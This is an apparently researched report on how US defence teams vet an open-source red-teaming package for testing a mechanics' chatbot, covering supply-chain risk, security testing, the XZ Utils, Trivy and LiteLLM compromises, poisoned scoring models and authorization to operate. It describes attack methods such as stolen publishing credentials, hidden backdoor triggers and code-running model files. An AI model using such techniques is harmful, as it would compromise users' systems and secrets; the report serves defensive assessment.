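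**Community health and security practices** include the level of activity, how rigorously maintainers review contributions, the policy on disclosing flaws and the maintainers' record. High activity used to be a fairly good sign, but many contributions may now mean that a few overworked maintainers are approving code they have barely read. Checking how many of the last 20 accepted changes had a second person raise a substantive point would be more informative than measuring activity.

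**Licence compliance and legal risk** can be hard to review even when a package has a permissive licence, because one of its 80 dependencies may have a copyleft licence, which obliges anyone who distributes the software to provide its source code on the same terms. Wennergren's memo is still helpful here. Using the software inside the government usually doesn't trigger this duty, but giving a modified copy to someone outside it can. The chatbot team should take legal advice before sharing its version of the tool with an ally.

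A tool's scoring model needs its own licence check. Open-source licences do not restrict fields of use, but companies release some models under custom terms that may exclude military work. The Department requires assessors to document licence risk together with security and operational risk.

On these facts, a manager could reasonably find the package suitable for testing the chatbot, at one fixed version and with a scoring model that the team has assessed separately. Another manager might reject it because one maintainer can publish alone. That would be a little strict, but the decision would rest on a fact about this package, whereas Sherman warns against refusing tools only because they are open source.

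### CISA's guide and the 2025 supply-chain memo

CISA, which advises civilian agencies on security, published a guide to open-source software on 30 July 2026. The guide does not bind the Department, but its approach is similar. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, CISA considers open-source software "no more or less risky than other software" and sees the main difference as the chance to check the code directly. *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA recommends a formal review before adoption. An agency's information office might approve common libraries in advance and riskier components individually.

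CISA groups its questions under four headings, which *Open source code just as secure as proprietary software* lists as codebase, community, conduct and configuration. The first three overlap heavily with the Department's factors. Configuration, which covers whether the software is secure with its default settings, has no direct counterpart in paragraph 3.5.i. The chatbot team would have caught its first problem under this heading, because the package sent every reply to a commercial company's servers by default. CISA, however, has no separate heading for foreign influence.

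The guide is most useful for judging the scoring model. Developers can release a model under an open-source licence but keep its training data secret, so outsiders cannot fully check whether someone manipulated it. When that information is missing, CISA advises agencies to treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage it more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). By this standard, the small model that the team moved into the cloud may well not count as open source, and reading the package's code would reveal very little about it.

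A model's origin can also rule it out. Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Department from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and names the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The defence secretary may grant waivers case by case, including for evaluation. A team that uses a DeepSeek model for scoring therefore needs a waiver, even if the model performs well and runs safely offline.

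The Department of Defense's *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (June 2025) covers a wider range of supplier risks, in 12 categories that include finances, politics, labour, transport and foreign ownership. The Department issued this memo while setting up its Software Fast-Track initiative for quicker authorizations. Since open-source software counts as commercial, the memo arguably covers the red-teaming package. However, many of its requirements assume that the supplier is a company, and four volunteers are unlikely to have an incident response plan or a supply-chain policy to provide.

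Some of the categories can be adapted to open-source projects, where over-reliance on a single source means having one maintainer and financial distress means having no funding. The memo also defines foreign control strictly. A foreign interest's power to direct a company counts "whether or not exercised", so a company can meet the definition even if the foreign interest has never used that power.

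### Does it matter where the maintainer lives?

In August 2025 the security company Hunted Labs reported that the file-searching tool fast-glob had a single maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, who lived in Russia and worked for the technology company Yandex. Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reports that more than 5,000 projects and at least 30 ready-made software packages in the Department used fast-glob. Nobody had found malicious code in it. Malinochkin replied that he had started the project before joining Yandex, that anyone could audit the code, and that nobody had ever asked him to tamper with it.

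The case against relying on such a tool assumes that a hostile government can pressure people within its reach, which is hard to dispute. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told Nextgov/FCW that Malinochkin might be "totally fine" but lives under a legal system he does not control. Barnes is now a president at an investor in Hunted Labs, which sells supply-chain security, but his point does not depend on who makes it. US Senator Cotton (2025) made a similar argument about Chinese law in a letter asking the national cyber director to track contributions from developers in adversary nations.

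The next premise is that such people are therefore more likely to insert malicious code. That is plausible, but neither Cotton nor Hunted Labs compared rates. Cotton's best example of an actual attack is the back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, spent years earning the maintainers' trust before planting the back door. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or where they lived, so a record of contributors' nationalities would have listed whatever nationality Jia Tan claimed.

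Tracking contributors by nationality has a serious problem, because a spy can invent a name and a country. A rule that relies on declared location will mostly catch people with nothing to hide, such as an honest programmer in Moscow who gives his real details. It would still catch the case that worries Barnes, in which the security services later approach that programmer.

Another premise is that reviewing the code is not good enough. XZ Utils supports this too, because the back door got past the project's own review and into published releases, and an engineer discovered it only while looking into slow logins. So the dispute comes down to two unknown quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an ordinary maintainer puts malicious code into a release in a given year, let *k* be the number of times higher that chance is for a maintainer within an adversary's reach, and let *d* be the share of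 malicious code that review catches. A reviewed package from the riskier maintainer is safer than an unreviewed package from the ordinary one when

kp(1 − d) < p, which means d > 1 − 1/k.

If pressure from a hostile state makes sabotage three times as likely, review has to catch more than two thirds of it to make up the difference. If it makes sabotage ten times as likely, review has to catch more than 90 per cent, which looks optimistic against an attacker as patient as Jia Tan. Nobody seems to have measured either the increase in likelihood or the share that review catches for open-source projects. A team can therefore sensibly use location to decide which packages to read first, but it is a poor reason to leave the others unread.

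Review is better evidence about the version a team already has, while the maintainer's situation matters mostly for future versions. If the chatbot team reviews one version and stays on it, pressure on the maintainer next year cannot affect the team's copy until somebody updates it. A team that installs every update automatically should care a great deal about who writes the updates.

An employer's control of a project is a stronger warning sign than a maintainer's nationality. Hunted Labs also examined easyjson, a library for handling a common data format, and found that developers affiliated with the Russian company VK Group had made over 85 per cent of the changes, according to Cyber Security News' *Critical Open Source Easyjson Library Under Full Control of Russian Company*. A manager at VK could presumably tell an employee to alter the code as part of their job. Malinochkin, by contrast,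 said that fast-glob had never been part of his work for Yandex. As Hayden Smith, a co-founder of Hunted Labs, told Nextgov/FCW, depending on a single maintainer would be extremely risky even without the geopolitics.

The Department's rules leave room for this kind of judgement. In July 2025 Hegseth told the Department not to procure software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence that presents risk to mission accomplishment". Cotton's letter quotes the order without the words about risk to the mission, which makes the order look like a flat ban. The full wording still requires an official to consider what the software does. Sherman earlier noted that a 2018 law on suppliers with obligations to foreign governments exempts open-source software, but he still expected managers to consider the danger and ask who reviews contributions.

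If one of the red-teaming package's four maintainers turned out to live in Russia, the manager should find out whether that person can publish releases alone, have someone review their recent changes, and pin the version. Replacing the package might make sense if a good alternative exists. Maintaining a separate Department copy is usually a bad idea, since Sherman warns that such versions increase the risk of losing support.

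### When the tool's owner sells the model

Suppose instead that the start-up behind the package sells language models, and that the mechanics' chatbot runs on one of them. The company then has a reason to want a low attack success rate. It could leave out the attacks that work best on its own model, or supply a scoring model that is lenient towards that model's style of answer. Even if it does neither deliberately, it might train its next model on the package's published prompts, which would improve the score much more than the model's safety.

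None of the nine headings mentions a commercial conflict of interest. The foreign influence factor covers ownership by an adversary, but not by a company with a product to sell. The closest fit is governance, where the assessor can check whether people outside the company may approve changes and whether the company has accepted new attacks that made its own model look worse.

The company's involvement also has benefits. The company pays people to maintain the tool and knows how its models fail. Because the attack list is public, a rival can point out what is missing, which it could not do if the company's product were closed.

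Whether the package is suitable depends on what the manager wants to use it for. It is suitable for finding faults, because if it gets the chatbot to give a dangerous repair procedure, the failure is real no matter who wrote the prompt. But the owner's interest is a reason to doubt a report that almost nothing went wrong, so a team that wants to show that faults are rare should add its own attacks and a scoring model from somebody else.

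### When the Department has designated the vendor

Anthropic, the AI company that sells the Claude models, is the obvious test case. It has also released open-source test software, including Petri, which uses one model to probe the behaviour of another. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth formally determined that Claude's presence in Department systems was a significant supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

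Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, calling it "illegal and baseless" and finding that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but that designation remained in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It covers Department work and does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic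 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Legal commentary on the case covers Claude and Anthropic's products but does not address open-source code. "All Anthropic products" could easily include a free package that the company publishes and updates. But the appeals court's reasoning applies poorly to such a package. The judges relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and on the company's ability, at least in theory, to push updates. A team with a fixed copy of a Python package can read and change all of the code and refuse updates. The statute also concerns procurement, and whether downloading a free file counts as procurement is debatable. If the tool calls Claude to write the attacks or score the replies, however, the ban plainly covers that use of Claude.

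A routine check might miss this issue because the June 2025 memo tells teams working on national security systems to look for products on a restricted list kept under section 3252, while the surviving designation rests on the other statute. An exception to the software instruction would not help either, because the removal order is a separate document. Before using a package like this, a program manager should get a written answer from the chief information officer's staff. A contractor should get one from the contracting officer, since a wrong guess could put the contractor in breach. If the test can't wait for the answer, the team should use a different tool.

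## Checking the security of the tool's code and behaviour

A manager deciding whether the red-teaming package is suitable mostly judges the project behind it. If the package passes, security reviewers examine the software itself, one fixed version at a time, and compile a file of evidence for the authorizing official. The file lists the package's components, records how its developers built it, and reports the results of several kinds of test and the remaining flaws. Each item can rule out some problems but is nearly useless against others, as attackers showed several times in 2026.

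### What the Department wants to see

The Department of War's September instruction requires all software running on the Department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its composition, build integrity and application security (paragraph 3.5.a). Apart from the exclusion for research money, the instruction does not exempt test tools or brief use, so a package that a tester needs for one week has to meet the same condition as the chatbot.

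The services and agencies must keep an accurate software bill of materials (SBOM) for all software that they develop, acquire, integrate or operate (3.5.b). They must also produce that software with a secure, automated build process that records its provenance, a verifiable history of its origin and build (3.5.c). This rule is hard to apply to open-source packages, because outside developers have already built them. A team could rely on the project's own build record, but rebuilding the package from source on a Department system seems closer to the rule's wording.

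The required tests are static and dynamic code analysis, fuzz testing, penetration testing and secure-code review (2.8.f). Together they must cover at least eight subjects, including login controls, encryption, hostile input, leaks through logs and flaws in dependencies (3.5.f). The Department wants teams to automate as much of this testing as they can. It still requires periodic tests by independent government testers and a tracked list of the findings (3.5.d).

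The risk decision requires this evidence (3.5.g), and monitoring continues for as long as the software is in use (3.5.h). Vendors and developers must also report critical flaws by a deadline that the chief information officer sets. The Department probably could not enforce this on four volunteers who have signed no agreement. The chatbot team can subscribe to the project's security notices instead, but it will learn of a flaw only when everyone else does.

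Some of the evidence needs protection because source code, SBOMs and test data with a specific military application count as controlled technical information (3.5.e). The public package does not count, but attack prompts that the team writes around a particular vehicle's repair manual probably do.

If the chatbot belongs to the Army, the U.S. Army's *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025) requires a third party to carry out the first assessment of any software that is new to a system's authorization package, so the chatbot team cannot do that assessment itself. The team can do later assessments once the authorizing official has confirmed in writing that it has the training and resources. The policy's short list of activities for every system has static analysis, dynamic analysis and fixing flaws, but not fuzz testing or penetration testing. Although the policy also brings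 in a longer DISA checklist, a team should compare its plans with the 2026 instruction too.

The system's owner records the results in a security plan, which covers the flaws found, the measures that reduce the risk and the strategy for continuing assessment. The owner then uploads the evidence to the system's record in the Enterprise Mission Assurance Support Service (eMASS), the database that holds authorization paperwork, and an independent assessor checks the work. An owner who cannot get the assessment done files a justification in eMASS as part of a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of unfinished security work. The justification must include the cost and the effect on the mission, and the Army weighs it against the risk to the system and to the rest of the Army. Requests to depart from the policy itself go to the Army's chief information officer. Waiving the Department's instruction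 requires a separate request, because an Army exception does not cover it.

The amount of testing a tool needs depends on what it does. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires critical components in the most important systems to have a level of assurance that matches the system's criticality and the component's function. A package that attacks a chatbot in a test environment would rarely count as a critical component, but a run-time monitor that can shut down a targeting system probably would, even if the same people wrote both.

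### What each check can show

SBOMs are most useful when someone announces a flaw, because a team can search them and find out within minutes whether it has the affected version. At other times, reviewers compare them with databases of known flaws. Neither use helps with a flaw that nobody has reported. For example, if an attacker has tampered with a release, the SBOM still lists it under its correct name and version number, so reviewers see nothing wrong.

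A provenance record lists the source repository, the exact version of the source and the system that built the package. Reviewers can use it to spot a package published by an unusual route. *Incident Report* (2026), from the security staff of the Python Package Index (PyPI), recommends Trusted Publishers, a feature that lets a project's build system publish with short-lived credentials and attach a provenance record. The record does not show that the source is harmless, or that the right people controlled the build system at the time.

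Static analysis examines code without running it, looking for patterns such as a password written into the program or outside input that reaches a system command. It can cover code that a test run would never reach, but it produces many false alarms. Python is harder to analyse because the code a program loads may not be determined until it runs. An analyser that reads only Python source will also miss anything an attacker has compiled into machine code.

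Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching what it does. In a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords, the reviewer records which files the package opens and which addresses it tries to contact. This is the most direct way to find out whether a tool sends data outside, but it covers only what happens during the run. A September 2026 fault in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which programs send requests to many companies' language models, shows this limit. One version ran out of memory, with one process growing to 61 gigabytes, but only when the model provider kept failing while a separate storage service was unreachable (LiteLLM, 2026). A test that switched off one service at a time would have missed the fault. The cause was a change that ran records of failed requests through a helper for hiding credentials, the sort of change a security reviewer would normally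 welcome.

In fuzz testing, a program generates huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. For a red-teaming package, the important inputs are the replies from the model under test, because the package deliberately provokes the model into producing strange text. A fuzzer easily detects a crash, but it can detect a wrong result from the package only if someone has written a rule for it, such as that the number of replies received must equal the number in the report.

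Penetration testers try to break into a tool by any means they can, and they are good at finding flaws in permissions and design. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports two such flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in LiteLLM. One let a user with read-only access take over the gateway, and the other let any user redirect requests to an outside server and capture API keys. Both were well-known kinds of mistake, and version 1.83.9 fixed them. When a penetration test finds nothing, how much confidence the result justifies depends on the testers' skill and the time they had.

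A human reviewer can consider what the code is for, which no scanner does well, but there is too much code to read it all. If the red-teaming package has 6,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 300 an hour, the package takes 20 hours. If its 80 dependencies average 10,000 lines each, they take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Nobody will do that for a test tool, so in practice reviewers read the package and trust its dependencies.

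### Packages that turned hostile

Attackers often get in through a maintainer's account. In September 2025, attackers used a fake login page to trick a developer into giving up a password and one-time code, then put malicious code into at least 18 JavaScript packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025), a company that scans new releases noticed and told the developer. The attacker who put a back door in XZ Utils in 2024 was a maintainer, and included part of its trigger only in the released archives. Comparing the archives with the public source code would have revealed the difference. The malicious XZ Utils releases were public for about five weeks.

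The most relevant case for a security review began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026 an attacker with stolen credentials published a malicious version, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that projects use to run Trivy automatically, so they pointed to malicious code. The malicious scanner was available for about three hours and the malicious add-on for about twelve. Trivy's makers had replaced their credentials after an earlier breach, but not all at once. AVID's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) suggests the attacker may have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

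Checking version numbers would not have helped users of the add-on, because the labels had not changed. The effective defence is to refer to code by its commit hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code does. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks security flaws, gives the same advice.

LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, and the malicious scanner stole the tokens that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. These versions searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that the official source repository had no matching release, so a comparison with the source would have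 caught this attack. Instead, a bug exposed it by making the malware start new processes until machines crashed. Trend Micro, a security company, attributes the discovery to luck.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so there would be only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every one were malicious. Over the full 2 hours and 32 minutes, people downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute, from which PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest.

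In August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) names the defence contractors Thales and Airbus U.S. Space & Defense among the organisations affected. CloudSEK, which analysed a similar set of files, says its figures show exposure, not confirmed breaches.

LiteLLM then made its release process much stricter. It signed its container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October 2026 its own system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces this to a master key that the project put in a public repository by mistake in May. The team noticed the key and flagged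 it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The attacker used it to obtain an owner's access token and then those of two engineers. LiteLLM had relaxed its rules that same week so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker used one stolen account to start the release and another to approve it.

A malicious version of LiteLLM was downloaded about 49,000 times in under two hours. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the malware within six minutes. It was in files that run whenever Python starts, so users who ran Python's installer to check for the bad version triggered it again. The signature was valid. However, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the container image's build record named the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A reviewer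 comparing the names character by character would have caught the extra hyphen, which an automatic check for a valid signature would have missed.

| Would this check have stopped it? | XZ Utils, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the SBOM with known flaws | No | No | No |
| Checking the signature | No | No signature to check | No |
| Checking the build record for the exact source | No record to check | No record to check | Yes |
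| Comparing the package with the public source | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A trial run in a sealed environment | Unlikely | Probably | Probably |
| Waiting three days before installing | No | Yes | Yes |

The measure in the last row takes the least effort. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, for example, three days. Security companies scan new releases within minutes, so the delay does not rely on other users being infected first. It also holds back urgent fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scan for known flaws so that security updates can bypass the delay. A disconnected network gets the same protection without this setting, because malware that stays available for only two hours is gone long before an update arrives.

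The Trivy scanner's part in the March attack is awkward for the Department, which requires dependency scanning in its build pipelines, but giving up scanning would be a mistake. Trivy did so much damage because it ran where it could read LiteLLM's publishing tokens, which it didn't need for scanning.

### Where AI assurance tools are different

Some model files can run code when they are loaded. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and whoever makes the file can add other instructions. Some other formats store only numbers and are much safer. A tool that downloads a scoring model may therefore run a stranger's code, which a scan of the tool's own source code would not cover.

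Many tools also send text to a model on a company's servers, which is why the authorizing official first refused the chatbot team's package. Paragraph 3.6.b of the instruction bans giving non-public information to outside AI services, but it is debatable whether the ban covers testing. The paragraph's heading is "AI in Software Development", MeriTalk reported the rules as ones for developers, and a tester who uses a model to score replies is not writing software. However, the wording of 3.6.b is broader than the heading and includes documentation. Even if the ban does not cover testing, the chatbot team cannot send out the repair manuals, because they are controlled information and other rules forbid it.

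Telemetry is the automatic reporting of how a program is behaving. The Department wants it for its own monitoring, so a reviewer needs to check where the reports go. An open-source package may send its makers usage statistics that include model names, error messages or fragments of prompts. Reports that stay within the Department's systems can also expose sensitive information. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that one of its features could copy access keys in plain text into logs and monitoring data, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

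A tool that downloads data when it runs can change its behaviour even if its version is fixed. In January 2026 the developers of the LiteLLM gateway made a formatting error in a public file of model prices, and for about 20 minutes installed copies fell back on older data. The effect was trivial, but it reached users who had not updated anything. If a red-teaming package fetches its attack prompts in the same way, its maintainers can change the test without changing the version number.

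AI tools tend to have many dependencies because they connect to many companies' models, and those connectors change quickly. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for the French company Mistral AI's models, during a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM, a library for connecting to many companies' models, was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package. A team that tests one chatbot can often remove most of the connectors without losing any function it needs.

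Red-teaming packages contain text that is meant to look hostile. Some include the harmless strings that antivirus makers publish for testing their products, and others include prompts requesting malicious code. A security scanner on a defence network may delete the files containing this text or block the traffic that carries it. If the package keeps running without the missing material, the team runs a weaker test without knowing it.

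An assurance tool may hold keys to the model as well as read the data under test. Microsoft (2026) reported that intruders who had probably entered through an exposed LiteLLM gateway harvested its secrets, collected data from its database and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. A red-teaming tool with similar keys would be just as attractive to intruders. It should have only the access the test needs, and lose it when the test ends.

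### The 2026 defence authorization act

Congress addressed several of these risks in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Department 180 days to produce a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of its AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering, data leaks, malicious prompts and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for the Department to develop a framework of security standards for the AI it acquires and to apply that framework to contractors.

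Neither section is specifically about test tools. The scoring model is an AI model that the Department would be using, so a policy under section 1512 ought to apply to it. It is less clear whether the policy would cover the ordinary Python code around the model. Section 1513 works mainly through contracts, so it would be relevant if a contractor supplied the package along with the chatbot, but would have little effect on a team that downloaded it for free.

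The 180 days ended in June 2026. The chief information officer approved the software instruction at the end of August, but its references do not include the act. For AI security, the instruction directs teams to the Department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide of July 2025, which predates the act. A team reviewing a tool today should work from the instruction and that guide, and ask the authorizing official's staff whether anything newer applies.

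### The red-teaming package under review

Suppose an outside reviewer takes the version the chatbot team wants and starts with the inventory. Three of the 80 dependencies have known flaws. Two of the flaws are in functions that the package never calls, and a newer version fixes the third. LiteLLM is among the 80, and the package accepts any version of it above an old minimum, so a fresh installation at noon UTC on 21 October would have fetched the malware.

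The team writes a short connector to its own chatbot and removes LiteLLM, which brings the count down to 55. It keeps the connector as a separate plug-in to avoid maintaining its own version of the whole package. It then creates a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency and a hash of its contents. A plain list of version numbers, such as the output of the `pip freeze` command, would not reveal that somebody had swapped the contents.

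Static analysis gives 140 warnings. The reviewer dismisses nearly all of them, but one shows that the package loads its scoring model from a pickle file. The team has already replaced the outside scoring service with a small local model, and now gets that model in a format that stores only numbers.

Next the reviewer runs the package in a sealed environment with fake keys. The package tries to reach a server that collects usage statistics and a site that supplies new attack prompts. The team turns off the statistics collection and saves a fixed copy of the prompts. It also blocks every outgoing connection except the one to the chatbot, because the package's telemetry setting may not control what its dependencies send.

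In the fuzz test, the package hits an error while reading about one in 500 malformed replies and records those attacks as unsuccessful. A chatbot that gave garbled but dangerous answers would therefore look safer than it was. The team changes the report to count these errors separately. It also finds that the network's virus scanner has deleted a file containing 60 of the 1,000 attack prompts, and that the package ran the other 940 without warning that any were missing. Security staff add that file's hash to the scanner's allowlist, which is safer than exempting the whole folder.

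A penetration tester finds that other users of the same cloud account can read the log, including the successful attacks and the chatbot's access key. The team restricts access to the log and issues a new key that only allows sending messages to the chatbot and expires after the test.

Most of the remaining risk is in the 55 dependencies that nobody has read. They have no known flaws, but one of them could contain a back door. The blocked network would make it hard for a back door to send anything out, but it could still alter the scores or misuse the connection to the chatbot. Somebody may have manipulated the scoring model during its training, and none of these checks would reveal that. The locked versions will also become outdated, so a scan next month may find flaws that this one could not.

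The reviewer records all of this in the security plan, together with the hashes, the settings and the network rule. The network rule matters most because, if a tester later reopens the connection to get newer prompts, a back door in any of those 55 packages could send the manuals out.

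## Authorization to run the tool on a defence system

The reviewer's file on the red-teaming package now goes to the authorizing official, who has to judge the system and its setting as well as the package. By granting an authorization to operate (ATO), the official accepts the risk of running one system in one setting. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires the official to weigh the risk to the organisation's operations and property, to individuals, to other commands and to the country. An ATO therefore does not certify that a product is good, and when a vendor advertises that a product "has an ATO", the authorization applies to somebody else's system.

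An authorization to operate (ATO) covers the people and procedures around the software as well as the code, so a different mission normally needs a separate decision. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the authorization process for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that program managers and contractors often wrongly assume that an approved software list or another program's ATO lets them run the software too.

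The official must be a government employee with expertise in the technology involved. Deputies may do much of the work, but the official must make the decision personally and may withdraw it at any time. If the system's risk is high or very high, the component's chief information officer must also record whether they agree before the official issues the ATO.

### The seven steps

The Department adapted its framework from one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards body. Much of the work is choosing and checking controls, which are security requirements such as a rule on who may read a log.

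| Step | Who acts | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The component's leaders set roles and risk tolerance; the system owner and authorizing official define the system | A risk assessment, an agreed boundary and an entry in the component's register |
| Categorize | The system owner and the information's owner propose a category; the official or a deputy approves it | A rating of the harm from leaked, altered or unavailable information, recorded in the security plan |
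| Select | The system owner and the providers of shared controls choose; the official or a deputy approves | A security plan listing the controls, and a monitoring strategy |
| Implement | The system owner and the providers of shared controls | A security plan updated to match what they built |
| Assess | An assessor whom the official or a deputy selects | A security assessment report, followed by the owner's plan of action and milestones |
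| Authorize | The authorizing official | An authorization decision document |
| Monitor | The program manager, the assessor and the official | Updated versions of these documents |

The boundary determines what the ATO covers. For the chatbot team's test environment, it should include the chatbot, the package, the scoring model and the storage for the logs. If the scoring model were outside the boundary, the team would need a security agreement with whoever ran it, and the official would have to consider everything that passed between the model and the test environment.

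People can disagree about how to categorize a system. Controlled information can be placed at impact level 4 or 5, depending partly on whether the system counts as a national security system, and commanders tend to think their systems do. Carroll reports that most programs prepare their development environments for level 5 as a precaution, because moving up to it midway is more disruptive than starting there.

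NIST's catalogue has over 1,000 controls, and several hundred of them apply to a typical military system. A team can avoid most of the work of implementing them by building on a platform that the Department has already authorized. According to Carroll, an application designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80 per cent of its controls. The chatbot team would still have to implement the controls specific to its own test, such as those governing who may start an attack run and which connections stay open.

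The assessment step uses the package reviewer's findings. The 55 dependencies that nobody has read belong in the assessment report as a remaining risk, and any flaw the team still intends to fix goes into the plan of action and milestones. The authorization package consists of the assessment report, the plan of action and milestones, the security plan, and the official's decision document.

The official can grant an authorization to operate, grant one with conditions, issue an interim authorization to test, or refuse. The interim authorization would suit an environment the team needs for only a few weeks.

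### When a component needs only an assessment

A Python package doesn't need its own authorization to operate (ATO) because it isn't a system. Under the Department of Defense's 2022 instruction, software, hardware and external services that form part of a system go through Assess Only. The team compiles security evidence about the component, an assessor reviews it, and the evidence becomes part of the host system's authorization package.

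In a full authorization, the official decides whether to accept the risk of a whole system. With Assess Only, the host system already has its boundary, category and controls, and the assessment determines whether the new component changes the risk enough to need a new decision. Both routes require evidence, including the security file on the red-teaming package.

A Department laptop on an office network is normally part of a system that already has an ATO, so a package installed on it would go through Assess Only. A stand-alone laptop is a separate system that needs its own authorization, and the package is one of that system's components. These rules don't cover a university researcher who tests a public model on a university machine, unless the university is running it on the Department's behalf.

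The cloud test environment needs an ATO from the program's official in addition to DISA's authorization of the cloud. If it already has that ATO, the package and its scoring model can enter through Assess Only. Otherwise, the team has to take the environment through all seven steps and should include the package from the start.

A disconnected classified network has its own ATO and usually its own authorizing official. The package is still only a component, so Assess Only fits again. The code is also the same, so the team can reuse much of its earlier file, and the inventory, hashes and static analysis should carry over. The assessment of the surrounding environment has to be redone because the official needs to know who can read the log of successful attacks and how updates will arrive.

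If the team installs the package on its own server and connects it to the classified network, the server is a separate system that needs an authorization to operate (ATO) and an agreement covering the connection. If the system handles Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, it also needs an authorization under the intelligence community's rules. Some military officials can grant both authorizations, but many cannot.

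### What the AI tailoring guide adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI models. The infrastructure that hosts a model needs an ATO, while the model goes through Assess Only. This holds whether the host is an on-site server, a commercial cloud, a weapon or a small device in the field. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, but the host's authorizing official makes the final decision.

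The chatbot team will find the guide most useful for its scoring model. A model's file should record where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and the results of its scans and security tests. The file for a small model from a public website will probably be missing information about training, and the official will have to decide whether the sealed environment makes up for that.

The guide also links attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data, to the controls that reduce them. It draws on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. Teams are expected to use the AI scanning tools in a Department catalogue in addition to the ordinary scanners on the host. If administrators fix a serious flaw in the host, the team should retest the model in case the fix changed its behaviour. For the chatbot, this could mean repeating all 1,000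 attacks, even if the fix looked routine.

Under the guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. An official could therefore properly authorize the red-teaming tool because it leaks nothing, even though its scoring model misses one in ten harmful answers. The guide also calls for test results to be included in the authorization package of the AI system under test. The tool's figure of 4 per cent would then reach the official deciding whether to authorize the chatbot, but neither authorization makes an official responsible for checking that figure against a human reader's judgement.

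Most of the guide is advice, and teams choose which parts suit their system. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though teams should use it in their annual reviews. According to the guide, there is no general answer to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reasonably ask for quite different evidence on the same scoring model.

### Conditions, expiry and changes

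An ATO can last up to three years, but Carroll found that few programs meet enough of the controls for an official to be comfortable granting the full term. A program with only one year of guaranteed funding may get a one-year ATO, since nobody can promise money for security after that. However long the ATO lasts, the program manager must have the system reviewed at least once a year.

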